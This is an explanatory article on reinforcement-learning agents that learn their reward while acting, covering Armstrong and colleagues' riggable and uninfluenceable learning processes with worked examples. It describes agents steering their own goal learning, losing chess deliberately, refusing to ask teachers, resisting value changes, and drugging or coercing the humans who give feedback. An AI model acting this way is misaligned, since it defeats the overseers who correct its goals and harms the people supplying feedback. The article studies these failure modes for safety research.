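# Rational agents that can influence what they learn about their own reward

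## Agents that learn their reward while they act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score. A rule called the reward function sets the score. In the textbook case, a designer writes this rule before the agent starts, and it doesn't change. Some agents instead learn their reward function from evidence they receive as they act, most often from what people tell them, and try to do well by whatever reward function they arrive at. Their actions affect which evidence they receive, so they can influence which goal they end up with. The usual standard of rational choice, maximising expected reward, may not suit such an agent, and an agent that meets the standard may not be safe.

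Designers turn to learned rewards because good reward functions are hard to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to compute a score from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures a clean table will often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the robot's owner. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a cycle in which the designer tries a simple stand-in for the real goal, sees the agent find an easy behaviour that scores well on it, adds a condition and tries again.

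People can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither define nor demonstrate, so Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They trained a neural network on the answers to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour, and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the agent to earn high predicted rewards. Nobody had a ready-made reward function for backflips, but a simulated robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

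### Learning first, or learning on the job

Designers usually learn a reward function and train an agent to maximise it in separate stages. They collect feedback, fit a reward function to it, and freeze that function before training begins, so nothing the agent does during training can change it. But the feedback concerns an agent that has hardly learned anything yet, and training takes the agent into situations that nobody judged.

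Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

The same thing happens with language models. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A grader built from the same model as the writer supplied the reward, and a stronger model stood in for the human expert whose judgement counted. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps as the writer got better at getting high scores from the grader. Even at its best point, training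 against the original grader achieved only 8% of the available improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. Ye and Benton then interrupted training at intervals, collected new written critiques of the current outputs and retrained the grader on them. This achieved all of the available improvement, using a third as many expert judgements for stories, and a tenth as many for research plans, as training directly on the expert's scores would need.

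Some researchers want models to keep learning after release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that a deployed model gains nothing from the tasks it encounters, and proposes a loop in which the model learns from records of its own use, then is redeployed and collects better records. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as feedback on the previous reply. Neither method uses an explicit reward function, so a theory of reward functions applies to them only loosely.

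Assistance games come closer. In these games, a person and an assistant share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created such a game in an environment based on the block-building video game Minecraft, where the assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, saw the person break off a block, inferred the correct height and removed the other extra blocks itself. It was learning its goal and pursuing it in the same run. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

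Armstrong and colleagues study an agent with a single life and no separate training stage, which learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. They point out that the human's feedback itself then becomes a target for optimisation.

### Histories, policies and environments

The formal setting of Armstrong and colleagues has few parts. On each turn the agent takes an action and receives an observation. For the table-cleaning robot, an action might be lifting a cup or asking a question, and an observation might be a camera image or a spoken answer. A history is the record of all the turns so far. After m turns it has the form

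h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 … a_m o_m

where each a is an action and each o an observation. The interaction lasts exactly n turns, and a history of that length is a complete history.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action after each history. It may be a matter of chance, so in general it gives probabilities: P(a | h_m, π) is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h_m. An environment, written μ, is the matching rule for the world, and gives the probability P(o | h_m a, μ) of each observation after a history and an action. Policy and environment between them fix how likely any complete history h is. One multiplies through the turns:

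P(h | π, μ) = product over all turns of P(action | history so far, π) × P(observation | history so far and action, μ)

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a prior, written ξ, which assigns a probability to each environment in some set, and it revises these probabilities by Bayes's rule as observations arrive. To find how likely a history is by the agent's own lights, one averages over the environments:

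P(h | π, ξ) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) × P(h | π, μ)

All of this is standard. What is less usual is the treatment of reward. A reward function R gives a single number R(h) to each complete history h, a score for the whole life instead of for one step. (Designers who prefer a reward at every step can add the steps up.) A learning process, written ρ, is a rule that says for each complete history how probable each candidate reward function is:

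P(R | h, ρ)

The learned reward is the reward function, or weighted mix of reward functions, that this rule yields at the end. Any rule that turns a transcript into probabilities over reward functions meets the definition, whether or not it tracks anything sensible. The transcript includes the agent's own actions.

### The value the agent maximises

The agent chooses the policy with the highest value, where the value of a policy is

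V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

The formula first gives each complete history h a value, which is the average of its scores under the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that the learning process gives each reward function after h. For example, if h leaves the process evenly split between a reward function that scores it 10 and another that scores it 2, then h has a value of 6. The formula then weights the value of each history by how likely the policy makes that history, and adds up the results. Partway through its life, the agent computes the same sum over the histories that are still possible.

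An agent is rational with respect to a belief about its reward if it maximises expected reward under that belief, which the learning process supplies. In the formula, the history is both what the agent scores and the evidence that determines how to score it. An action can therefore raise the total either by bringing about a history that the likely reward function rates highly or by increasing the probability of a reward function that gives high rewards.

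One can also fold the inner sum into a single function of h, as Armstrong and colleagues do, and say that the agent maximises that function. The agent then has one fixed, though complicated, goal. This matters for rationality because the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility presume that the agent has a stable set of values, as London and Mohseni (2025) observe. The folded function is stable, unlike the learned reward, but it is debatable which of the two should count as the agent's values.

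The formula describes an idealised agent that foresees its own learning and plans around it. Christiano and colleagues' robots did neither. The algorithm pushed them towards whatever behaviour the reward predictor scored highest at the time.

The idea of such an agent goes back to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was concerned with machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that an agent designed to maximise its expected rewards will often work against human goals, because maximising those rewards is not one of them. He instead defined value learners, which can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function (the economist's term, used here to mean the same as a reward function), provided that the designer specifies what counts as evidence about it. *Value learners and wireheading*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains in plain language how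 these agents relate to the formula. The agent considers every possible future history and weights its utility by the chance of making that future happen and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if it did.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses the same sum over possible worlds, with a term for the probability that each utility function is "correct" in a given world. Armstrong notes that "correct" has no moral meaning in this formula. For such an agent, a moral fact is any fact that its programmers have made relevant to its values. Dewey's scheme also depends heavily on what the designer chooses to count as evidence, and the formula includes no test of whether that choice was good.

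### The banker and the doctor

Armstrong and colleagues use a small example to study these agents. A child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and asks one of its parents. The parent always gives a definite answer, and from then on the child's reward function is the one the parent named.

The interaction lasts a single turn. The child asks either the mother (M) or the father (F), then observes either "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), so there are four complete histories. There are two candidate reward functions, R_B for a career as a banker and R_D for a career as a doctor. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so R_B assigns 10 to every history and R_D assigns 1.

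| History | Probability of R_B | Probability of R_D |
|---|---|---|
| MB: the mother answers "banker" | 1 | 0 |
| MD: the mother answers "doctor" | 0 | 1 |
| FB: the father answers "banker" | 1 | 0 |
| FD: the father answers "doctor" | 0 | 1 |

There are also four environments, μ_BB, μ_BD, μ_DB and μ_DD, where the first letter stands for the answer the mother would give and the second for the father's. The child's prior assigns a probability to each environment, and Armstrong and colleagues vary this prior from case to case while keeping everything else fixed. The example assumes that 10 units of a banker's reward and 1 unit of a doctor's are on a common scale, which the value formula needs because it adds scores from different reward functions.

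### Learning a fact and learning a goal

It is tempting to think of the child's uncertainty as the ordinary kind, like uncertainty about the weather. Suppose a woman thinks that rain tomorrow is 30% likely and is about to look at a forecast. She expects a wet forecast with probability 0.4, which would raise her belief in rain to 0.6, and a dry one with probability 0.6, which would lower it to 0.1. On average her belief will be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is where she started. Armstrong shows that this holds for any hypothesis h and any observation o:

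P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o) = P(h)

He calls this result "conservation of expected evidence". The woman can decide how far her belief is likely to move by consulting a different forecast, or none, but she cannot choose which direction it will move on average. Bribing the forecaster to predict sun would not help her either, because it would not change the weather.

The child's belief is different, because under the rule in the table the answer "banker" need not report anything that was true of the child beforehand. The answer makes R_B the child's reward function, and no later discovery could show that it was mistaken. The balancing sum still works for each choice of parent, but the two choices may balance at different points, because the child's action helps determine which reward function is correct. Armstrong therefore adds a condition, which he calls "conservation of expected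 ethics", that no action may change the expected probability that any given utility function is correct. The designer has to build this condition in, because Bayes's rule does not supply it when the agent's actions can affect the answer.

Armstrong's post *Learning values versus learning knowledge* illustrates the difference with the concept of a chocolate bar. The concept is hard to define crisply, but an AI that dealt with people would probably learn it well enough to know what they meant by the words. If the AI were given the goal of creating chocolate bars while the definition was still open, accuracy would no longer serve it in the same way, because a definition that included something cheap to make would let it score higher.

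Not every question about a goal is like this. If both parents were simply reporting what the child was suited to, asking them would be much like reading a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when it only uncovers a reward function that the environment has already fixed, and riggable when its expected result depends on the agent's policy. (Where a person's own preferences shift in the course of the conversation, it is harder to say what there is to uncover.)

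### What it takes to be safe

For an agent of this kind, "safe" means meeting three requirements, which concern only how the agent handles its own learning.

The agent must not steer what it learns about its reward. It may ask a question to find out the answer, but it may not choose whom to ask, or how to word the question, to get a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

An agent that learns its reward while it acts must not sacrifice reward with certainty. As Armstrong and colleagues define it, one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, from the same point in a history, every outcome it could lead to is worse than every outcome of the other, according to every reward function that the learning process might select. Someone who cannot decide whether she cares about money or health makes this mistake if she takes a course that is sure to leave her both poorer and sicker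 than another would. Her uncertainty doesn't justify the choice, because the course is worse for her whichever of the two she turns out to care about.

People who find that they have taught the agent the wrong thing must also be able to change what it pursues, without the agent resisting or evading the change. Armstrong points out that an agent with no motivation would do nothing, not even learn, so it must have some values from the start, and most values give it a reason to resist changes to them. An agent that learns while it acts has plenty of opportunity to do so.

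These demands are modest, because an agent could meet all of them and still do great harm if people taught it a bad goal and it learned that goal faithfully. They are also hard to meet together. Armstrong and colleagues remark that a learning process which humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so the access that lets people correct the agent also tends to let the agent steer its own learning. They add that designers who want to prevent this have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance.

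## When an agent can steer what it learns: rigging and influence

A history includes the agent's actions, so a causal path runs from the agent's policy to its actions, then to the history, and then to the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues draw this path as a causal graph, followed by a graph they would prefer, in which the reward function depends on the environment and not on the policy. In the second graph, the agent's actions still affect how much reward it earns, because they affect what happens, but they no longer affect the reward function itself.

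Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use similar graphs in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to work out what an agent has reason to do. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to its reward. A path does not prove that the agent has such a reason, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another.

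*Rigging is a form of wireheading* (wireheading is an agent's interference with its own source of reward) describes a bot that runs an online forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to see the hidden sections, and users have that right if they can type the password. If the bot can only send a fixed message asking for the password, it can find out whether users know it but cannot change whether they do. If the bot can send any message it likes, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and then let them all in.

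### A reward that the environment has fixed

To define uninfluenceable exactly, Armstrong and colleagues introduce a second rule, written η, which says for each environment how probable each candidate reward function is. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable, given the agent's prior ξ, if there is some rule η for which

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

for every complete history h and every reward function R. The agent's uncertainty about its reward then comes entirely from its uncertainty about which environment it is in, together with any chance that η itself leaves open.

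Whether the equation can hold depends on the prior. Suppose the child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor is certain that its parents agree, and assigns probability 1/2 to μ_BB and 1/2 to μ_DD. Let η select R_B in μ_BB and R_D in μ_DD. If the mother answers "banker", the child knows that it is in μ_BB, so the equation gives R_B probability 1, as the child's learning process does. The other three histories work the same way. The environment determines the career before the child asks, and either parent's answer reveals which environment the child is in.

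In an uninfluenceable process the policy drops out of the agent's expectations. Averaging over all the ways that a partial history h_m might continue gives

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(μ | h_m, ξ) × P(R | η, μ)

The policy π appears only on the left, because the agent's belief about the environment obeys conservation of expected evidence.

### Riggable and unriggable processes

Armstrong and colleagues turn this consequence into a definition of its own. For a complete history h, they define the expected reward function as the weighted mix

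e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

which is itself a reward function, since one can add and scale reward functions history by history. A learning process is unriggable for the prior ξ if, from every partial history h_m, the average

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h)

is the same under every policy π. Otherwise the process is riggable. One can check this by arithmetic, without asking what the process is about. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plainer introduction to the same results, accordingly calls unriggability a syntactic condition and uninfluenceability a semantic one.

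Now suppose the child is certain that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so all the probability is on μ_BD. Only two histories are possible. The expected reward function is R_B if the child asks its mother and R_D if it asks its father, so the process is riggable. The child knows both answers in advance, so it learns nothing by asking, and it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother, because R_B gives more reward.

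In this example, the mother says "banker" with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_BD), and the father with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_DB). These are equal exactly when P(μ_BD) = P(μ_DB), so the process is unriggable when the child considers the two kinds of disagreement equally likely.

A learning process can sound careful and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to find out whether people want cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom lies while the other tells the truth. One procedure is to ask a random guard immediately and treat the answer as final. This may well give the wrong answer, but it is a proper learning process. Another procedure is to work out which guard is truthful, and to ask that guard and accept the answer only when sure. If the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and would say "cake", but death is easier to provide,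 it does best by never becoming quite sure, or by forcing the red guard to say "death". The second procedure is riggable because it lets the AI decide when, and whether, the answer will count.

### When the parents' answers are coin flips

The remaining prior gives each of the four environments a probability of 1/4, as if each parent decided by tossing a coin. If the child asks its mother, it ends up with R_B half the time and R_D half the time, so the average is ½R_B + ½R_D. Asking the father or choosing a parent at random gives the same average, so the process is unriggable.

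It is still influenceable, as a short proof by contradiction shows. Suppose some rule η satisfied the equation for an uninfluenceable process.

1. After the mother says "banker", the child is in μ_BB or μ_BD with equal probability, and the learning process gives R_B probability 1. The average of P(R_B | η, μ_BB) and P(R_B | η, μ_BD) must therefore be 1. Neither can exceed 1, so both equal 1.
2. After the father says "doctor", the child is in μ_BD or μ_DD with equal probability, and the process gives R_D probability 1. By the same reasoning, P(R_D | η, μ_BD) = 1.
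3. In μ_BD, then, R_B and R_D both have probability 1, which is impossible.

When the parents disagree, then, there is no fact about the child's proper career for it to discover. (Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for any process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does. The coin-flip process would count as uninfluenceable in their sense.)

### The reward function as a fair game

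If a process is unriggable, one can speak of the expected reward function partway through the agent's life without saying how the agent will behave afterwards. Write it e_ρ(h_m, ξ). For every action a that the agent might take next,

Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e_ρ(h_m a o, ξ) = e_ρ(h_m, ξ)

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which may rise or fall with each bet but whose expected value stays the same. An agent with an unriggable process may be sure that its expected reward function is about to change, but it cannot predict the direction of the change or choose an action that pushes it in a particular direction.

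An agent that can't rig its learning process can still control how much it learns. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a coin toss determines the reward function, and looking at the coin changes the variance of the agent's later belief but not its average. Turning the coin to heads by hand would also change the average, so a learning process that allowed this would be riggable.

*Reward function learning* separates two demands in the definition, that the current probabilities equal the expected future ones and that they not depend on the policy. Consider a robot that can pull one lever to make cooking its goal or another to make washing its goal. A rule that gives even odds until the robot pulls a lever does not depend on the robot's policy, but it fails the first demand if the robot already intends to pull the cooking lever. A rule that takes this intention into account would give cooking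 probability 1 from the start, but it would depend on the policy. No rule meets both demands in this case, but one can if the owner has already decided on the chore and the robot only has to ask.

Rigging also affects training. Algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimate an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to, work for unriggable processes but can fail for riggable ones. Under a riggable process, the robot cannot determine a step's value when taking it, because a later step may change the reward function. For example, it may cook two pizzas and then walk across the room to pull the cooking lever, only so that the pizzas earn reward. Under an unriggable process, a robot that thinks cooking and washing are equally likely to be the rewarded task can count half the cooking reward immediately. It will later turn out to have earned all of that reward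 or none of it, but the average is the same.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can benefit from influencing an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white, and its reward function R_white gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black, and its reward function is R_black = 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

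The agent gets R_white with probability 1/2 whether or not it swaps, because swapping only means it gets R_white on tails instead of heads. The process is therefore unriggable, but an agent that swaps will earn its reward when its opponent wins. Losing a competitive game is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps and then loses on purpose.

The swap does not change the expected reward function. The two reward functions add up to 1 for every game, so an even mix of them gives every game a score of ½. Unriggability fixes this average but not which reward function goes with which situation. The agent gains by pairing a goal with the side from which it is easiest to reach.

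Impatience can give an agent a similar reason to interfere. In *Rigged reward learning*, a household robot expects its owner in an hour, and the owner is equally likely to switch it to tidying or to cooking. If the robot sets the switch itself at random now, the odds stay the same and it gains an hour of work. But half the time it will be doing a chore the owner would not have chosen.

Suppose the two goals are equally likely, a session of tidying earns a reward of 6 if tidying is the goal, a session of cooking earns 10 if cooking is the goal, and the wrong chore earns nothing. A robot that must act without knowing its goal does best by cooking, with an expected reward of 5. A robot that will learn its goal before acting expects ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8. Settling the question therefore raises the robot's expected reward by 3, whether it hears from its owner or tosses a coin. Setting the switch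 to cooking would add a further 2. An unriggable process removes that further gain but still gives the robot no reason to prefer the owner's answer to the coin.

An uninfluenceable process provides that reason. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* compares two rules for an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward or randomise it. If only the human's answer counts, the process is uninfluenceable and randomising teaches the agent nothing. If either result counts, the agent can influence the process, even though the odds are the same whether it waits or randomises.

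### How extra information upsets the balance

Unriggable processes that an agent can influence are also fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the coin-flip child's process is unriggable only if the child considers the two kinds of disagreement equally likely, and almost any new information about one parent will make one kind more likely than the other. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and concludes that she will say "banker" with probability 3/4, while the probability for its father remains 1/2. Then μ_BD has probability 3/8 and μ_DB only 1/8. The child can now raise its chance of becoming a banker by asking its mother, so the process has become riggable.

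Strictly, if the child could come across the diary during the interaction, the process was riggable all along, because the definition of unriggable requires the balance to hold from every partial history. But a designer who checked only the odds at the start would miss the problem. If the parents have agreed on a career beforehand, their answers have a common cause, so the balance between them doesn't depend on a coincidence. The diary then does no harm, because anything it reveals about the mother's answer also applies to the father's.

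### The equivalence theorem

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the policy cancels out when the expected reward function is averaged over possible histories. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process ρ, there is an equivalent uninfluenceable process ρ′, possibly with a different set of environments and a new prior over them. Both processes give the same probabilities for observations after every history and action, and the same expected reward function after every complete history. A policy's value depends only on these probabilities and reward functions, so the same policies are best under both processes.

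In a one-turn case like the child's, the construction starts, for each environment, with the present expected reward function and adds the change that each available action would bring about there. The coin-flip child starts at ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" would add ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" would subtract the same amount. The construction adds the changes for both parents' answers, even though the child will hear only one.

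| Environment | Constructed reward function | Its score, with R_B = 10 and R_D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D | 14.5 |
| μ_BD | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DB | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DD | (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the child is in μ_BB or μ_BD with equal probability. The average reward function of these two environments is R_B, and the average score is (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10. If she says "doctor", the child is in μ_DB or μ_DD, where the average reward function is R_D and the average score is (5.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 1. The father's answers give the same averages.

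To make the sums work, this solution gives μ_BB one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. No parent named that goal, which would penalise the child for doing well as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues note that 2R_B in μ_BB, 2R_D in μ_DD and zero in the other two environments would work equally well, in which case no career would matter to a child whose parents disagree. More generally, μ_BB can have any reward function R, as long as μ_BD and μ_DB both have 2R_B − R and μ_DD has 2R_D − 2R_B + R. The child behaves the same way in every case, so its behaviour cannot show which of these is its "true" reward.

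The strange rewards are needed only if one keeps the original four environments with equal probabilities. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* replaces them with a story in which a ghost has already decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are now two environments, one for each decision, and only the ordinary rewards R_B and R_D. Each parent still says "banker" half the time, so the child's experience is the same as with the coin flips. The two versions differ only in what the parent who wasn't asked would have said, which the child never finds out.

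In another version of the example from Armstrong and colleagues, the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then it sees both. The process is still unriggable, but the child now learns exactly which of the four environments it is in, so no assignment of rewards to those four will work. To preserve the theorem, Armstrong and colleagues add twelve environments they call impossible, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. All sixteen are equally likely, and the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, so the child's predictions are the same as before.

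The theorem offers little protection in the chess example. Suppose a fact about the world already settles whether white or black ought to win. If white ought to win, the coin lands heads when the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails when it swaps them. If black ought to win, the results are reversed. Heads and tails still each come up half the time, and the agent's reward is now a fact it cannot alter. Swapping changes only which side the agent plays. The agent still swaps and loses on purpose, because the equivalence preserves its best policy.

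A proof that a process is unriggable therefore shows that we can describe the agent as learning a fact about some set of environments. It doesn't show that the designers would consider those environments possible, or that the agent has stopped manipulating the process they built. For that, they need a rule η that works with environments they consider possible and rewards that somebody might want.

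### What an uninfluenceable process leaves open

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process may still be learning the wrong fact. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. The rule "do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do what the infant says", "do the opposite of what the adult wants" and any rule that never learns.

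A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a more serious objection, and considers this line of mathematics most likely a dead end. In the commenter's example, a learning process always selects a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change that reward function, but it has a strong motive to drug the teacher. The example is sound, and it shows that making a process "uninfluenceable" protects the choice of reward function but not the person who supplies the evidence. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that an agent should not be able to choose its own goal.

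Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process may still want to learn faster, and may use undesirable means to do so, such as forcibly interrogating the user about their preferences. The agent would be trying to get the answer sooner, not to get a particular answer.

Since processes that rely on human feedback are rarely free of rigging, *Reward function learning* suggests accepting a little of it in exchange for other good qualities, and calls for research on how to measure and control it. Armstrong and colleagues likewise hope for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify at run time. One possible starting point for measuring rigging is the difference between the expected reward functions under two policies, which they use to explain their theorem. This difference is zero for every pair of policies when a process is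 unriggable. But its size depends on the scale of the rewards, and in the chess game it is zero even though the agent deliberately loses every match.

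## Whether the agent that steers its learning is irrational

Armstrong and colleagues describe a case in which a riggable learning process leads an agent to act in a way that looks plainly irrational. The child choosing between banking and medicine is again certain that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". But asking the mother now reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career it ends up with.

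| Choice | Score by R_B | Score by R_D | Reward function the child ends up with | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

The child asks its mother, because it will then count 9 units of reward instead of 1. But asking the father would give it one more unit by either of the reward functions it might have (10 instead of 9 by the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's).

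### Sacrificing reward with certainty

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Their exact definition starts from the candidate reward functions, meaning all those to which the learning process gives some probability after at least one complete history. A policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to a policy π, from a partial history h_m onwards, if

R(h) > R(h′)

for every candidate R, every complete history h that π could still produce and every complete history h′ that π′ could still produce. The worst result of π has to beat the best result of π′ by every candidate's scoring, so an agent that takes a reasonable gamble and loses does not meet the definition.

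Armstrong and colleagues give a proof that an agent following its best policy never makes this sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable, meaning that the expected result is the same under every policy. For two candidates, R_B and R_D, the proof goes like this.

1. Suppose that the best policy, π′, did sacrifice reward with certainty to some other policy π. By R_B's scoring, every result of π is better than every result of π′, so one can choose a threshold t_B that lies between them. One can choose a threshold t_D for R_D in the same way.
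2. Let p be the probability that an agent following π ends up with R_B. It scores above t_B when it ends up with R_B and above t_D when it ends up with R_D, so the value of π is more than p × t_B + (1 − p) × t_D.
3. Let p′ be the same probability for an agent following π′. The value of π′ is less than p′ × t_B + (1 − p′) × t_D.
4. If the process is unriggable, p and p′ are equal. Then π has a higher value than π′, and π′ was not the best policy after all.

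This contradiction does not arise for the child with the penalty, because its probability of ending up with R_B is 1 if it asks its mother and 0 if it asks its father.

With more than two candidate reward functions, the proof needs a condition that Armstrong and colleagues do not state. An unriggable process has a fixed average reward function, but different mixes of candidates can have the same average, so the probability of each candidate may still depend on the policy. Suppose an agent presses a left or a right button and then sees a red or a green light, each with probability 1/2. After the left button, red selects R_1 and green selects R_2. After the right button, red selects R_3 and green selects R_4.

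| | Left, red | Left, green | Right, red | Right, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| R_2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| R_3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| R_4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

An even mix of R_1 and R_2 gives the four histories scores of 5, 5, 2 and 2, and so does an even mix of R_3 and R_4, so the process is unriggable. Regardless of the light, the agent scores 3 if it presses left and 4 if it presses right, so it presses right. Yet all four reward functions give either left-hand history a higher score than either right-hand one. The guarantee does hold for any number of candidate reward functions if the probability of each one is the same under every policy. Uninfluenceable processes, which only uncover a reward function that the environment has fixed, always meet this condition.

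### What a relabelling can do to a riggable process

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. For every riggable learning process, some relabelling makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another but keeps the rule for which answers select which candidate. The replacement must preserve mixtures, so an even mix of two old reward functions becomes an even mix of their replacements.

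We can find one by starting from the last point in the history where two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, so that nothing the agent does afterwards affects the expected reward function. We make every new reward function give 0 to histories that include neither action at that point, and 1 less to a than to a′. We can still choose how much each function gives to a. We choose these values so that the reward function expected after a gives 1 to a, while the one expected after a′ gives −1 to a and therefore 0 to a′. The agent now chooses a, for a score of 1 instead of 0, although every candidate reward function gives more reward to a′.

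For the child who knows what both parents will say, the relabelled scores are as follows.

| Choice | New R_B | New R_D | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong and colleagues present the two results as an equivalence, saying that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling leads to a sacrifice. The four-candidate example above is a counterexample to one half of this. The other half, that every riggable process leads to a sacrifice under some relabelling, is sound. But it doesn't follow that a particular agent with a riggable process will ever sacrifice anything. For example, without the penalty, the child loses nothing under either reward function by asking its mother. If the agent's designers later change the rewards, though, the learning process does nothing to prevent a sacrifice.

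### A robot that asks its parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares, four by three. A robot starts with money one square north, a stethoscope one square south, its father one square west and its mother two squares east. R_B gives 10 for the money, R_D gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. The robot asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its reward function. If it asks neither parent, the learning process leaves it evenly split between R_B and R_D.

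They trained the robot with Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up. The robot's learned behaviour depended on its square and on whether it currently had R_B, R_D or the even mix, which makes 36 situations. For comparison, they trained a second robot whose reward function is always the one the mother would name, whether or not it asks her.

| What the robot expects | What the standard robot learns to do | Its reward by its own count | Its "true" reward | The comparison robot's reward |
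|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

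When the parents disagree predictably, the robot asks its mother a question even though it knows she will say "banker", because its reward function becomes R_B only when it hears her say so. It therefore takes five moves to reach money that is one square away. This sacrifices reward with certainty, because going straight to the money is better by 0.4 according to both reward functions.

When both parents would say "doctor", the robot refuses to ask. An answer would leave it with R_D and at most 0.7 units of reward. If it doesn't ask, it keeps the even mix, under which the money counts for 4.9 units (half of 10, less 0.1 for the move). *Cake, or death!*, an earlier discussion of agents that learn their values, describes the same refusal. An agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths at 1 unit each. It knows that its programmer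 would answer "cake", which would lead to 1 unit of reward. Without an answer, three deaths count for 1.5 units, so the agent doesn't ask.

Relative to the comparison robot, the refusal loses 1.0 of "true" reward and the pointless question loses 0.4. Yet the refusal isn't a sacrifice with certainty, because taking the money at once is optimal under R_B. An agent can therefore lose a lot of "true" reward by evading its teachers without doing worse under every candidate reward function.

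If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, but the robot can still influence it. The robot asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time, the mother would have given the same answer, and the robot earns 5.2 on average. The other half, it fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45.

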